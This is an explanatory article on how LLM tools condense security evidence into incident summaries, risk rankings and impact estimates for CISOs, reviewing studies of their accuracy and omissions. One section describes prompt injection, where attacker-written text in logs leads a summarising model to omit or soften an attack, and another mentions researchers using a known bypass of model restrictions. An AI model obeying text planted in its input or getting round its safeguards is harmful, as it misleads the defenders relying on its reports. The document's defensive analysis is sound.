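# AI decision support for chief information security officers: incident summaries, risk ranking and business impact estimates

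## What a CISO decides and what the tools supply

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data from theft, damage and interruption. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 49% of organisations reported having a CISO role in 2026, up from 31% in 2023. CISOs seldom examine an attack themselves. They base their decisions on material that other people, and increasingly software, have condensed for them, such as a one-page account of what happened, a list of weaknesses in order of urgency, or an estimate of the probable loss. Some of that software now relies on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt.

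### The decisions

The most disruptive decision is whether to shut down a system that the business needs. Shutting it down may cut off an attacker, but it will also stop the work that depends on it. A CISO cannot always give that order alone. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues write in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that an organisation's leadership team may hold the authority over such high-impact steps. They add that most incident response policies set out which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment.

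Other decisions concern who must be told about an attack. Laws in many places require companies to report certain attacks to a regulator, and lawyers and executives use facts supplied by the CISO to judge whether the company must report. The board of directors also needs an account. According to Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026), 95% of CISOs in one industry benchmark gave their boards regular updates, though the depth of the boards' engagement varied.

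A vulnerability is a weakness in software or its configuration that an attacker can exploit. Large organisations have more vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so the CISO has to decide which repairs to fund first, and often has to persuade someone else to pay. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) surveyed 69 CISOs and other senior security executives. Of these, 51% said that management and the security team work closely together on funding, and another 35% said that management takes the team's recommendations but sometimes overrides them. When a repair costs more than it seems worth, an executive can also accept the risk by knowingly leaving the weakness in place.

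### From log to briefing

All of these decisions draw on records that computers keep of their own activity. Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. A log is a running record of events. Detection software reads logs and network traffic and raises alerts, which are automatic notices of possible attacks. Some detectors use rules that each describe a known sign of malicious behaviour (Teuwen and Zambon, *Ruling the Unruly*, 2025). Others compare current activity with a baseline of normal behaviour and flag the differences.

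Alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. A junior analyst usually handles them first, following a rough script to decide whether the event can be safely ignored, according to *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022). If it cannot, the analyst investigates by looking up which account acted and on which machine, searching other logs for related activity, and trying to rule out an innocent explanation. If the evidence holds up, the SOC declares an incident, which is one or more events that people have judged to have harmed, or to threaten, the organisation's systems or data.

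The investigators then write a report that sets out their evidence. An incident summary is a much shorter account of what happened, what was affected and what was done, for readers who were not involved in the investigation. In an executive briefing, the incident may take up a paragraph, next to the legal and financial questions it raises.

Very little of the data a SOC collects ends up in a reported incident. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* describes a visit to one SOC where the logging and alert systems produced up to 100 gigabytes of data a day. Teuwen and Zambon give the clearest count of the later steps, from alerts to incidents, using 390 days of data from a commercial SOC on two of its clients, a large educational institution and a medium-sized IT company. Detection rules raised about 30 million alerts, and the SOC reported 42 incidents, which is roughly 700,000 alerts per incident and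 a new incident about every nine days.

These figures overstate what the analysts had to read. The researchers included alerts from rules that the SOC normally suppresses because they are too noisy, and the SOC counted an event as an incident only if at least one step of an attack had succeeded. Not every other alert was a mistake. Earlier research that Teuwen and Zambon cite attributed about a quarter of alerts to unsuccessful attacks and almost half to acceptable behaviour that happened to match a rule. The SOC believed, from its dealings with customers, that it had missed no incident within its scope, but those dealings would not reveal an intrusion that neither the SOC nor the customer had noticed.

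Estimates of daily alert volume differ widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a range from a few hundred alerts to well over ten thousand and notes that no standard benchmark exists. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey, the median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, but the largest organisations raised the mean to nearly 1,000. Filtering removes many alerts before anyone investigates them. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a SOC where filtering and deduplication reduced thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds that still needed manual work.

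A large share of alerts is never investigated. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by a security software vendor. The average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to manage them, and they investigated 37%. If those seven work eight-hour days, each investigates about 230 alerts a day, or one every two minutes. Yet respondents to Prophet Security's survey said a thorough investigation takes a median of about 45 minutes. The two groups of respondents almost certainly meant different things by "investigate", and many of the 37% probably got only a brief look. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, includes a calculation that spending even ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts.

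A year of work can be reduced to one number. In the main part of Crowley's survey, which went to SOC staff, 70% of respondents reported the number of incidents handled, which has been the most common SOC metric for ten years. Crowley complains that a board cannot interpret this number, because it can rise when a SOC gets better at detection or when it faces more attacks.

### How people condensed the evidence before software did

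The idea of automating part of this work dates back to at least 1980, when James P. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* for a customer that collected audit trails, an early form of log, weekly or monthly. Anderson proposed a program that would extract the records of users on a watch list, combine them into one record for each job or session, and print exception reports of "abnormal" use. People would still have to interpret those reports. *The real work of computer network defense analysts* (D'Amico and Whitley, 2008) describes the daily work of teams of specialists in the US Department of Defense who were still doing this kind of interpretation nearly three decades later. Some filtered alerts and logs for suspicious activity, and others analyzed what remained.

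*Cyber security is a dark art* (Da Silva and Jensen, 2022) draws on interviews with 15 CISOs and six other senior leaders between October 2019 and July 2020, before LLM tools were common in security work. The CISOs did the final summarising for the board. They gathered information from many sources, judged it, and explained their judgement in terms directors could follow. One said that naming a type of ransomware (software that locks up data until the victim pays) "means nothing" to a board, and instead described how vulnerable the company was, what an attack might cost and what it would take to reduce the risk. Another relied on "gut feeling" as well as data. An interviewee at a different firm said that a board is easy to mislead because its members do not know enough about the subject.

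The researchers recruited a small sample, largely through their own contacts, and the interviewer was himself a practising CISO, so the interviews cannot show how common each habit is. They do show that briefings in 2019 already left out most of the evidence, and that their quality depended on the judgement of the person giving them. CISOs also still need to explain security in terms that non-technical executives understand. In Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), a software vendor's survey of 650 CISOs, 85% named these executives' low cybersecurity fluency as an obstacle to working with them.

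### Three outputs

Software now helps at almost every step between the alert and the briefing. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) divides the work that follows an alert into filtering, prioritisation, correlation (joining alerts that belong to the same activity) and direct support for the analyst. Among Crowley's respondents, 79% used AI or machine learning in the SOC, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow.

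Three kinds of output reach the CISO.

| Output | Question it answers | What usually produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident summary | What happened, what did it affect, and what have we done about it? | An LLM that works from alerts, logs and analysts' notes |
| Risk ranking | Which problem should we deal with first? | Fixed formulas, decision trees and statistical models; LLMs in some newer tools |
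| Impact estimate | How much could this cost? | Arithmetic or simulation on ranges that people supply; an LLM may suggest the ranges |

How someone can check a result depends on the method that produced it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, uses a fixed formula. The same inputs always give the same score, so anyone who disputes a score can go back to the inputs. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model that learns from past cases to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. After 30 days, the estimate can be compared with what attackers did. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a common method for impact estimates, expresses risk as the frequency and size of financial losses. Its arithmetic is easy to repeat, so most of the doubt is about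 the inputs.

An LLM's summary has no such built-in test. Its wording can change from one run to the next, and a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. The reader has to check it against the evidence, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Errors in one output can also cause errors in another. If a summary doesn't mention that some logs are missing, a person who uses it to estimate the loss will be too confident about what the attacker took.

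### Tools that inform and tools that act

Some tools inform a decision and leave the next step to a person, while others act on their own, for example by isolating a device from the network, disabling an account or deleting a message. De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, illustrate the difference with database queries that an AI system writes. A query that only reads data can do less damage than software that changes the system, but it may still expose private information, run up costs or lead to a misleading interpretation. The data may also contain text that an attacker put there. They propose a design and do not claim to have proved it in live operations.

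Security tools acted automatically before LLMs. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* describes sensors that block activity without waiting for an analyst. AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps, usually with an LLM at their centre, have widened the range of actions a program might attempt. Priyesh Bansal, a product leader at the AI infrastructure company Cerebras Systems, told SC Media (2026) that an agent may correctly identify an anomaly but lack the business context to understand the effects of its response. A change to a live system often needs preparation with the engineers who run it, or the repair can cause more disruption than the original problem. TechTarget's *How CISOs can balance AI innovation and security risk* treats summarising incidents and prioritising alerts as good uses of AI, and advises stronger controls and human validation where a tool would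 revoke access or isolate a system. The SC Media and TechTarget articles offer practitioners' advice without supporting measurements.

Few CISOs had handed over such actions when Splunk surveyed them in July and August 2025. Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) reports that 40% used generative AI in their security functions and 6% used agents, although another chapter puts the share using agents for specific tasks, including containment, at around one in five. These figures are more than a year old and probably too low for today.

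The boundary between what people decide and what tools supply is also less firm than it looks. When a filter drops an alert, nothing changes on the network, but nobody investigates. A recommendation that an analyst approves without reading is close to an automatic action. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, over other available evidence.

### An invented case: the online retailer

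In this invented example, a service account at an online retailer reads the customer database at 02:10. Service accounts belong to software rather than people and regularly read databases, so the event could be routine. It could also be an intruder who has obtained the account's password. Outbound traffic logs, which would help show whether data left the company's network, are missing for six hours. A technical fault might have caused the gap, or someone might have caused it to hide a theft.

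The CISO has to decide whether to close the order system while the investigation continues. Closing it for a day costs $0.6m. Leaving it open costs nothing extra if there is no attacker. If an attacker is still inside and the system stays up, staff are 90% confident that the further loss lies between $0.5m and $20m.

The top of that range is forty times the bottom, and the staff allow a 10% chance that the true figure falls outside it. The range also applies only if the attacker is still inside, and nobody at the retailer has yet said how likely that is.

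In this case, an incident summary would describe the database read and, if it is a good one, the missing logs. A risk ranking would list the retailer's known vulnerabilities in order of repair, including any through which an intruder could have reached the account. An impact estimate would turn the staff's wide range into something the CISO can compare with the $0.6m.

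## How a tool turns an investigation into a summary

An incident summary is the result of a series of steps that starts with logs and analysts' notes. Each step uses only what the previous one passed on, so a fact left out early rarely reappears. The table gives a typical order, though products divide the work differently.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
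| Collect | Logs, alerts and analysts' notes | One searchable store of records | Records that no system kept |
| Link | Separate records | Groups that share an account, machine or address | Events with no shared detail to join them |
| Select | All the records | The few that fit the model's size limit | Anything the search missed or ranked too low |
| Prompt | Selected records, a question and instructions | One block of text for the model | Facts that the question doesn't ask about |
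| Generate | The prompt | A draft | Details, doubts and the order of events |
| Check | The draft and the evidence | A draft that passes, or a new attempt | Omissions, if the check covers only what the draft contains |
| Rewrite for executives | The checked draft | A paragraph in plain language | Qualifications and gaps in the evidence |

### Collecting and linking records

Later steps cannot recover a record that nobody kept. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, recommends copying all logs to a central server to protect against ransomware. The advice comes from its draft *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Data Breach Notification* (2021), as summarised in Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on data breach notification examples*. If a machine fails or an attacker wipes its logs, investigators still have the copies.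 The collection should also include analysts' notes, because they may contain the only record that a log is missing.

Most individual records mean little until someone connects them. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a malware infection. Intrusion alerts showed that a machine was exchanging data with malicious servers, but not who was using it. Authentication records tied the machine's network address to a named user, and web traffic records showed the same address downloading a malicious script, among many harmless downloads. Only the address linked the three sources, so the connection would have been much harder to find if the machine had changed address between these events.

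In this system, other software selects the records, and the LLM then makes such connections. Linking and selecting can therefore overlap, and a model can't connect two records if it receives only one of them.

### Retrieval: choosing what the model receives

An LLM can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Cadet and colleagues tested what happens when a tool simply fills this window with raw logs. Depending on the model, between 22 and 158 of the incident's 3,694 log entries fitted (0.6% to 4.3%). These were the earliest entries, and they mostly recorded harmless start-up activity. Every model identified the victim's machine, but none found the attacker's servers, which appeared only in later entries.

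Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual solution. Software searches for relevant material first and gives the model only what it finds. The version that Cadet and colleagues built works as follows:

1. A library of ready-made queries searches the logs for particular kinds of activity, such as suspicious certificates or unusual logins.
2. The software groups and counts the matches, which turns thousands of entries into short ranked lists.
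3. A second model converts each list into a series of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and picks the seven lists whose numbers are closest to it.
5. The LLM receives those lists, the question and a short description of the network. Its instructions are to answer with specific evidence or to state that the data doesn't contain the answer.

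The researchers tested this on 17 malware incidents with 129 questions and measured recall, the share of the correct answers that a model found. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 94%, DeepSeek V3 89%, and four GPT models between 64% and 69%. In the incident with 3,694 entries, retrieval raised Claude's recall from 50% to 100% and GPT-4's from 38% to 69%. Newer models may connect evidence better.

However, a better model can't recover information that is lost before the data reaches it. In one incident, the software kept only the ten most frequent items in each list and silently dropped an eleventh address that the attacker had used. In the largest incident, a 20,000-character limit on the prompt held recall to 27%, and raising the limit to 60,000 brought recall to 98%. The researchers had also written their queries for the kinds of attack in the test and checked them against known attacks. An unfamiliar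 attack might match none of the queries, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

The wording of the prompt also affects how many of an attack's steps a model reports. In a separate test on a simulated intrusion, Cadet and colleagues first asked for a narrative of the attack, then for a list of every step with its time. The two best models reported 96% of the steps when asked for the list, more than when asked for the narrative. Executives usually want a narrative, so a tool might do better to produce the list first and write the narrative from it.

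Some newer tools leave the searching to an AI agent. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven LLMs as such agents on 370 cases built from 56 reconstructed attacks, varying which logs were available. On average, the agents gathered enough evidence for only 44.3% of the attack actions that the available logs could have revealed.

### Summarising in segments

A tool can pass all the records through the model in pieces instead of choosing a few. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this with the output of forensic software. If the output exceeds a set limit, for example 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent splits it into segments. The model summarises the first segment, then receives that summary with the second segment and writes an updated summary, and so on to the end.

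The model reads every segment, so it doesn't depend on a search to find the relevant ones. But it rewrites the early material several times. A login in the first segment may look routine until the fifth shows that the account had been stolen, and by then the running summary may no longer mention the login. A second pass through the original records could recover it but would take more time.

Jajodia and colleagues ran their agent on 25 incidents with and without this summarising step. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran out of context on seven incidents and GPT-4o on eleven. Neither ran out when the step was included, and Claude's average share of correct answers rose by 12.5 to 31.9 percentage points, depending on the type of incident. GPT-5, which has a context window about three times as large, never ran out, but summaries still raised its score from 82% to 88% on network traffic and from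 65% to 76% on copies of computer memory, both of which produce large logs. On tasks with little text, its scores were about a point lower with summaries. That difference is too small to mean much, but it fits the idea that summarising helps most when there is a lot of irrelevant text to remove.

The best model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, correctly answered 82% of the questions in an average incident but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. The researchers also assumed that all the necessary evidence was intact and accessible, but the online retailer is missing logs.

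### Grounding the draft

Grounding means tying each statement a model makes to a specific piece of supplied evidence. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, describe a system that does this for incident reports. It doesn't give the model raw logs. Earlier software by the same team watches a network, estimates how far an attack has progressed and chooses a response. DeepFaith converts the results into four fields of text:

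- the estimated probability of each stage of an attack
- the times of the most important events
- the connections between the programs, files and machines involved
- the response that the software chose, with its reason.

In one example, the software gives a 78% probability that the attacker is moving from one machine to another. The prompt includes that figure so the report's wording can match the level of confidence. It also instructs the model not to make claims that the fields don't support.

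After the model has written a draft, the software breaks it into individual claims and looks for each one in the evidence. It then calculates a faithfulness score:

*faithfulness = claims that match the evidence ÷ all claims in the report*

If the score is below 0.8, the model tries again. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a report that scores 0.83 passes even though about one claim in six has no match.

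Phan and colleagues compared DeepFaith with three alternatives: a template that copies evidence into fixed sentences, the same LLM given less organised evidence, and that LLM prompted to reason step by step first. They checked 200 reports for errors.

| Method | Faithfulness | Invented events | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.72 | 5.2% | 120 |
| LLM alone | 0.68 | 21.4% | 180 |
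| LLM with step-by-step reasoning | 0.75 | 15.8% | 200 |
| DeepFaith | 0.92 | 6.1% | 130 |

Phan and colleagues write that DeepFaith reduced every type of error, but the template's summaries contained slightly fewer invented events. The template's weakness was missing critical evidence, with an error rate of 22.5%. The template's faithfulness score is surprisingly low for a method that copies its content from the evidence.

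Removing the final check lowered faithfulness from 0.92 to 0.86, and removing the part of the process that steers the model towards supported claims lowered it to 0.79. The main tests used Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, on simulated attacks in a test network, so the exact scores may not carry over to current products. Much smaller models scored between 0.84 and 0.89 with the same evidence fields, which suggests that well-organised evidence matters more than model size.

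A report can have a high faithfulness score and still be wrong, because the evidence fields contain another program's estimates. If that program has misjudged the stage of the attack, a perfectly faithful report will repeat the mistake. The score also doesn't measure completeness, because it counts only the claims in the report. A report with one well-supported sentence would score 1.0 no matter how much it left out, so Phan and colleagues separately track how much of the evidence each report covers.

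### What a citation proves

Many tools attach citations to their summaries, so that a reader can click on a sentence and open the log entry behind it. This proves that the entry exists, but the reader still has to check whether it supports the sentence. Suppose a summary of the retailer's incident stated that the service account "copied the customer database" and cited the database log for 02:10. The log entry shows only a read, which may or may not have been part of a theft.

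The same thing happened in the tests by Cadet and colleagues. When they asked which outside addresses an attacker might be using to control an infected machine, GPT-5.2 included Microsoft addresses that were in the logs but weren't evidence of an attack.

Citations can't reveal an omission either. A summary of the retailer's incident could cite a correct source for every sentence and never mention the missing outbound logs. To notice the omission, a reader would have to compare the summary with the evidence. In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents gathered sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could have revealed, but the citations in their reports supported only 25.0%.

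Some researchers want a second LLM to do part of the checking. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes an LLM that grades SOC reports on a five-point scale, and compares its grades with the average given by about three human experts. Close agreement would mean that the LLM generally rates reports as the experts do. It could still fail to detect a particular missing fact, and people who check summaries have found that omissions are common.

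### When the attacker wrote some of the evidence

Logs record what outsiders send to a system, including text they choose, such as the username in a failed login. If a tool puts those logs into a prompt, an attacker can write part of the prompt. The model may treat the attacker's text as an instruction, which is called prompt injection, and leave the attack out of the incident summary or make it sound harmless. The attacker doesn't need access to the summarising tool, because the SOC's own software delivers the text.

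Prompt injection is hard to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with an older attack in which people type database commands into web forms. Programmers can stop the older attack by making the database treat everything in the form as data. LLMs have no such separation between data and instructions. They predict the next token from all the text they receive, whoever wrote it, and the NCSC warns that a complete fix may never exist. The Record reports that the agency advises managing the risk through careful design and operation, which might mean limiting what organisations use LLMs for. Many of the SOC staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) raised concerns about this kind of attack without being asked.

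In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added hostile text to synthetic logs, which distorted an average of 38% of summaries with no defence and 16% with the strongest defence tested, restricting the model to fixed forms of output. They tested a single small model, GPT-4o mini. Their averages include kinds of attack that rarely or never worked, so the risk from the more effective kinds is higher.

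Another defence filters the logs before the model receives them. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a filter raised the share of hostile log text detected from 25.0% to 94.5% on the researchers' own test set, and it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless text. If these rates held in a SOC, a million harmless log entries would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Roughly one hostile entry in 18 would still get through, and an attacker who can send many variations needs only one to work.

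Deleting suspicious text may remove evidence of the attack. In *StateFence*, Dai (2026) points out that a string the model should ignore when it writes a summary may be essential when it lists signs of the intrusion. The system therefore uses a different defence depending on the task, and Dai reports that it reduced successful attacks without losing those signs.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes keeping the text but labelling its source. The tool would separate fields that the cloud provider recorded from fields that an outsider supplied, shorten the outsider's text, and mark it as data before the model receives it. The paper also warns that false details are more convincing in a report that is otherwise well grounded. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) covers a tool that writes programs to search logs, and suggests having people review those programs and comparing the results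 of repeated runs.

Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that citations make a system more transparent but don't stop hostile text from influencing its output. They recommend several layers of defence, including fixed limits, enforced outside the model, on what it can do. Such limits can stop a manipulated model from disabling an account but not from writing a misleading sentence, so a person still has to compare important summaries with the original records.

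### How the retailer's missing logs disappear

A summary can also mislead when nobody has interfered with it and every step has worked as intended. At the online retailer, the six-hour gap in the outbound logs includes the time when the service account read the customer database. The wording might change like this:

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Analyst's note | "Outbound logs are missing for six hours. We can't tell whether data left." |
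| Search result | "Outbound transfers from the database server: 0 found." |
| First draft | "We found no evidence in the available logs that data left the network." |
| Executive version | "There is no evidence that data left." |

The search finds no transfers because there are no records to search. The model may never receive the analyst's note, either because the tool searches only logs or because the note ranks too low to be retrieved. The words "in the available logs" in the draft still hint at the gap, but they look like padding to anyone who doesn't know about it, and the rewrite removes them.

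The final sentence is true, because nobody at the retailer has evidence that data left. It would probably pass a faithfulness check, since it matches the search result, and it could cite a real query. But it is misleading, because most readers will assume that someone looked where the evidence would have been. A director who reads it may conclude that the customer data is safe and there is little reason to close the order system.

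A small calculation shows how much the missing logs matter. Suppose that an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that data left, and that complete logs would record 95% of such transfers. If the logs are complete and a search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 5%:

*(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.048*

If the logs are missing, the search will find nothing whether or not data left, so the probability that data left stays at 50%.

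A company without sufficient logs may have to assume that someone accessed the data, even if it has no forensic evidence of this, according to *EDPB’s New Breach Guidelines Present Additional Challenges for Legal & Security Professionals*, the law firm Manatt's commentary on the European Data Protection Board's guidelines.

A tool could reduce the problem by first listing which logs exist for the period and where they have gaps, then including that list in every prompt. A claim that something didn't happen would need both a search that found nothing and logs complete enough to have recorded the event. The retailer's logs aren't complete enough. The executive version could still be one sentence: "We don't know whether data left, because six hours of outbound logs are missing."

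## How accurate the summaries are and what time they save

The retailer is invented, but security analysts at Google found similar omissions, as well as errors, in AI summaries of real incidents. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) asked 18 Google analysts to judge or edit summaries of 50 incidents. The analysts, most of whom had at least ten years' experience, took part between July and December 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the AI summaries.

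The researchers chose incidents from 2022 and 2023 so that LLMs were unlikely to have influenced the original, human-written summaries. They picked ten incidents each of cloud intrusion, cryptocurrency mining on company machines, exposed credentials, malware and phishing.

The model received the incident's ticket without the final summary. Analysts had recorded evidence, actions and conclusions in the ticket as they worked, so the model didn't have to investigate anything. It still had to identify which statements were current, because tickets can contain early guesses that later proved wrong. The prompt specified two or three sentences without technical words or dates.

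### Summaries the model wrote alone

Fifteen analysts read the tickets and compared each AI summary with the one a person had written at the time. The summaries were labelled only A and B. In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 128 times (61%) and the AI summary 83 times (39%). They also explained each choice, and the researchers counted the problems the analysts mentioned.

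| Type of incident | Analysts preferred the human summary | AI summary omitted important details | AI summary contained factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Cloud intrusion | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Exposed credentials | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Phishing | 49% | 24% | 34% |
| All | 61% | 35% | 42% |

Some errors would have changed how serious an incident seemed. One AI summary implied that security software had blocked a piece of malware before it could run, but the first stage had run and only the second was blocked. Another added that a project's owner was working to improve security, which the ticket didn't mention. An executive could easily take this to mean that someone was fixing the cause. A third gave the incident's internal codename as the name of the malware.

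The percentages are rough. The 211 comparisons covered only 50 incidents, so several analysts could have reported the same mistake. But the analysts may also have left out some faults, because they were explaining a preference rather than listing every fault. A summary could have both kinds of problem, so the share with at least one was between 42% and 77%.

### Omissions and factual errors

A factual error is a statement that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support. An omission is missing information that the reader needs. In one case of an exposed key, the human summary included the lack of evidence that anyone had used the key, but the AI summary omitted it.

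Analysts praised the AI summaries 87 times for including relevant details and criticised them 73 times for omissions. The human summaries also left things out, and one didn't mention that the attacker had got in through remote desktop software and created several accounts. The AI and human summaries differed much more in factual errors, with analysts reporting 89 in the AI summaries and 9 in the human ones. The model's main disadvantage was therefore its false or unsupported statements, except in malware cases, where analysts complained more often about omissions.

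The AI summaries were longer than the human ones, with a median of 349 characters against 264, but not necessarily more complete. Some of the extra text was filler, such as a remark that security systems had detected the intrusion. The prompt's instruction to avoid technical words may partly explain the omissions, because some of the details that analysts found missing were technical.

### Summaries that people edited

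In the second part of the study, analysts wrote some summaries from scratch and edited AI drafts for others. They edited 75 drafts and reported correcting at least a few factual errors in 59% of them. The median edit changed 27% of the draft's text. About a quarter of the drafts needed almost no changes, but analysts deleted some others and started again.

Two analysts who hadn't taken part in the earlier stages then compared the edited summaries with the original human ones. They preferred the AI-assisted version in 116 of 150 judgements (77%) and the original in 17 (11%), and rated the two about the same in the remaining 17.

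This is a strong preference, but AI may not be the whole reason. Analysts had written the original summaries during their normal work, perhaps under time pressure, while the edited ones were written for a study. A fairer test would have compared the edited summaries with ones analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment. The edited versions were also about 30% longer than the originals, and the judges may have liked the extra detail.

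The researchers didn't count the errors that remained after editing. The two judges recorded only which summary they preferred, and a reader can prefer a fuller, clearer summary even if it contains a false statement. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts may miss some errors.

A rough calculation shows how careful the editors would need to be. Analysts found factual errors in 42% of AI summaries and 4% of human ones. If editors fully corrected nine out of ten faulty drafts, about 4% of the finished summaries would still contain an error:

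*0.42 × 0.1 = 0.042*

So editors would have to catch about 90% of the faulty drafts just to match the accuracy of people working without AI.

Editing a draft took an average of 250 seconds, one minute less than writing from scratch (310 seconds), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208). Both times include reading an unfamiliar ticket, which probably took up much of the total. An analyst who had just investigated the incident would already know the facts and might write a summary or spot a draft's mistakes faster.

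Even if each summary does save a minute, the total time saved depends on how many summaries a SOC writes. The SOC that Teuwen and Zambon studied reported 42 incidents in just over a year, so it would have saved 42 minutes. A SOC that wrote up 100 tickets a day would save an hour and 40 minutes every day.

Analysts rated editing as easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. But one analyst said that writing a summary was a chance to check that the investigation had answered all the original questions. If software writes the first draft, the analyst may skip that check.

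The study covered one company and five types of incident, which made up about half of its analysts' investigations. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to current products.

### What newer models can do

The incident-analysis test by Jajodia and colleagues, published in March 2026, included newer models but set a different task. Each model had to investigate 25 incidents itself and answer 229 questions about them, rather than summarise a finished investigation. The incidents came from platforms that train junior analysts, and the evidence included network traffic, copies of computer memory, malicious files and phishing emails.

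The table shows six of the eleven models. The second column gives the average share of questions that a model answered correctly in each incident. The last two columns give shares of all the questions.

| Model | Average score per incident | Incidents with every answer right | Wrong answers | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82% | 8 of 25 | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 5 of 25 | 15% | 0.4% |
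| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 4 of 25 | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 3 of 25 | 19% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1 of 25 | 36% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0 of 25 | 23% | 8% |

The best models scored about twice as high as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belongs to the same generation as the model in the Google study. Newer models would probably write better summaries too, although this test didn't measure summary quality.

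If a model gives up on a question, a summary based on its work will probably omit the answer, whereas a wrong answer will put a factual error in the summary. GPT-4o gave up on about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never gave up, so most of their remaining failures were confident wrong answers, and most of the others happened because they ran out of the steps that the test allowed.

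The two best models failed mainly because they gave a forensic tool the wrong command or because an early failure made later questions impossible to answer. For example, a model that couldn't extract a malicious PDF from network traffic couldn't answer any questions about what the PDF did.

This also helps explain how Claude 4.5 Sonnet got every answer right in eight of the 25 incidents. Each incident had about nine questions on average. If the model had an independent 82% chance of answering each one correctly, it would get all nine right only about 17% of the time (0.82⁹ ≈ 0.17), or in about four incidents. Its errors instead tended to be concentrated in certain incidents, leaving others with none.

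Scores also varied with the subject of the question. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered every question about how attackers had scanned a network for weaknesses, and GPT-5 got 90% right. Scores fell to 71% for Claude and 67% for GPT-5 on how the attacker first got in, which executives are likely to ask about. They were 33% and 27% on the hardest memory investigation.

Because the training incidents were public, a model might have seen the answers. The researchers reworded the questions and removed names to make this less likely. They also tested GPT-5 on four incidents published after its training data ended, and it answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. That result is reassuring, but 20 questions is a small sample.

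GPT-5 also produced policy-violation errors, so the researchers used a known method of bypassing model restrictions to let it finish the test. A company using the model without this bypass might get no answer for some of its evidence.

The models did better at a simpler task, deciding whether an alert was real. GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 80 false alerts and recognised 52 of 55 real ones. But more than 40% of the alerts in this test were real, a far higher share than most SOCs see, and 80 false alerts are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent. LLMs also may not be the best tool for this task. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight LLMs with older statistical methods on 178 alerts, and one of the older methods had the best overall score.

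Other tests produced much lower scores. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a review by a security vendor, describes a Microsoft test in which models had to search 57 tables of logs from a simulated company. Models earned full credit for a correct answer and partial credit for useful steps, and the best model scored 0.368. In a test by Meta, questions had several correct options, and a model had to choose all of them and no others. Models correctly answered fewer than 30% of the questions about malware and about half of those about threat reports. The difference between a score of 82% in one test and 30% in another may therefore reflect how hard the questions are and how they are marked as much as the quality of the models.

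### Why a question-answering score doesn't measure completeness

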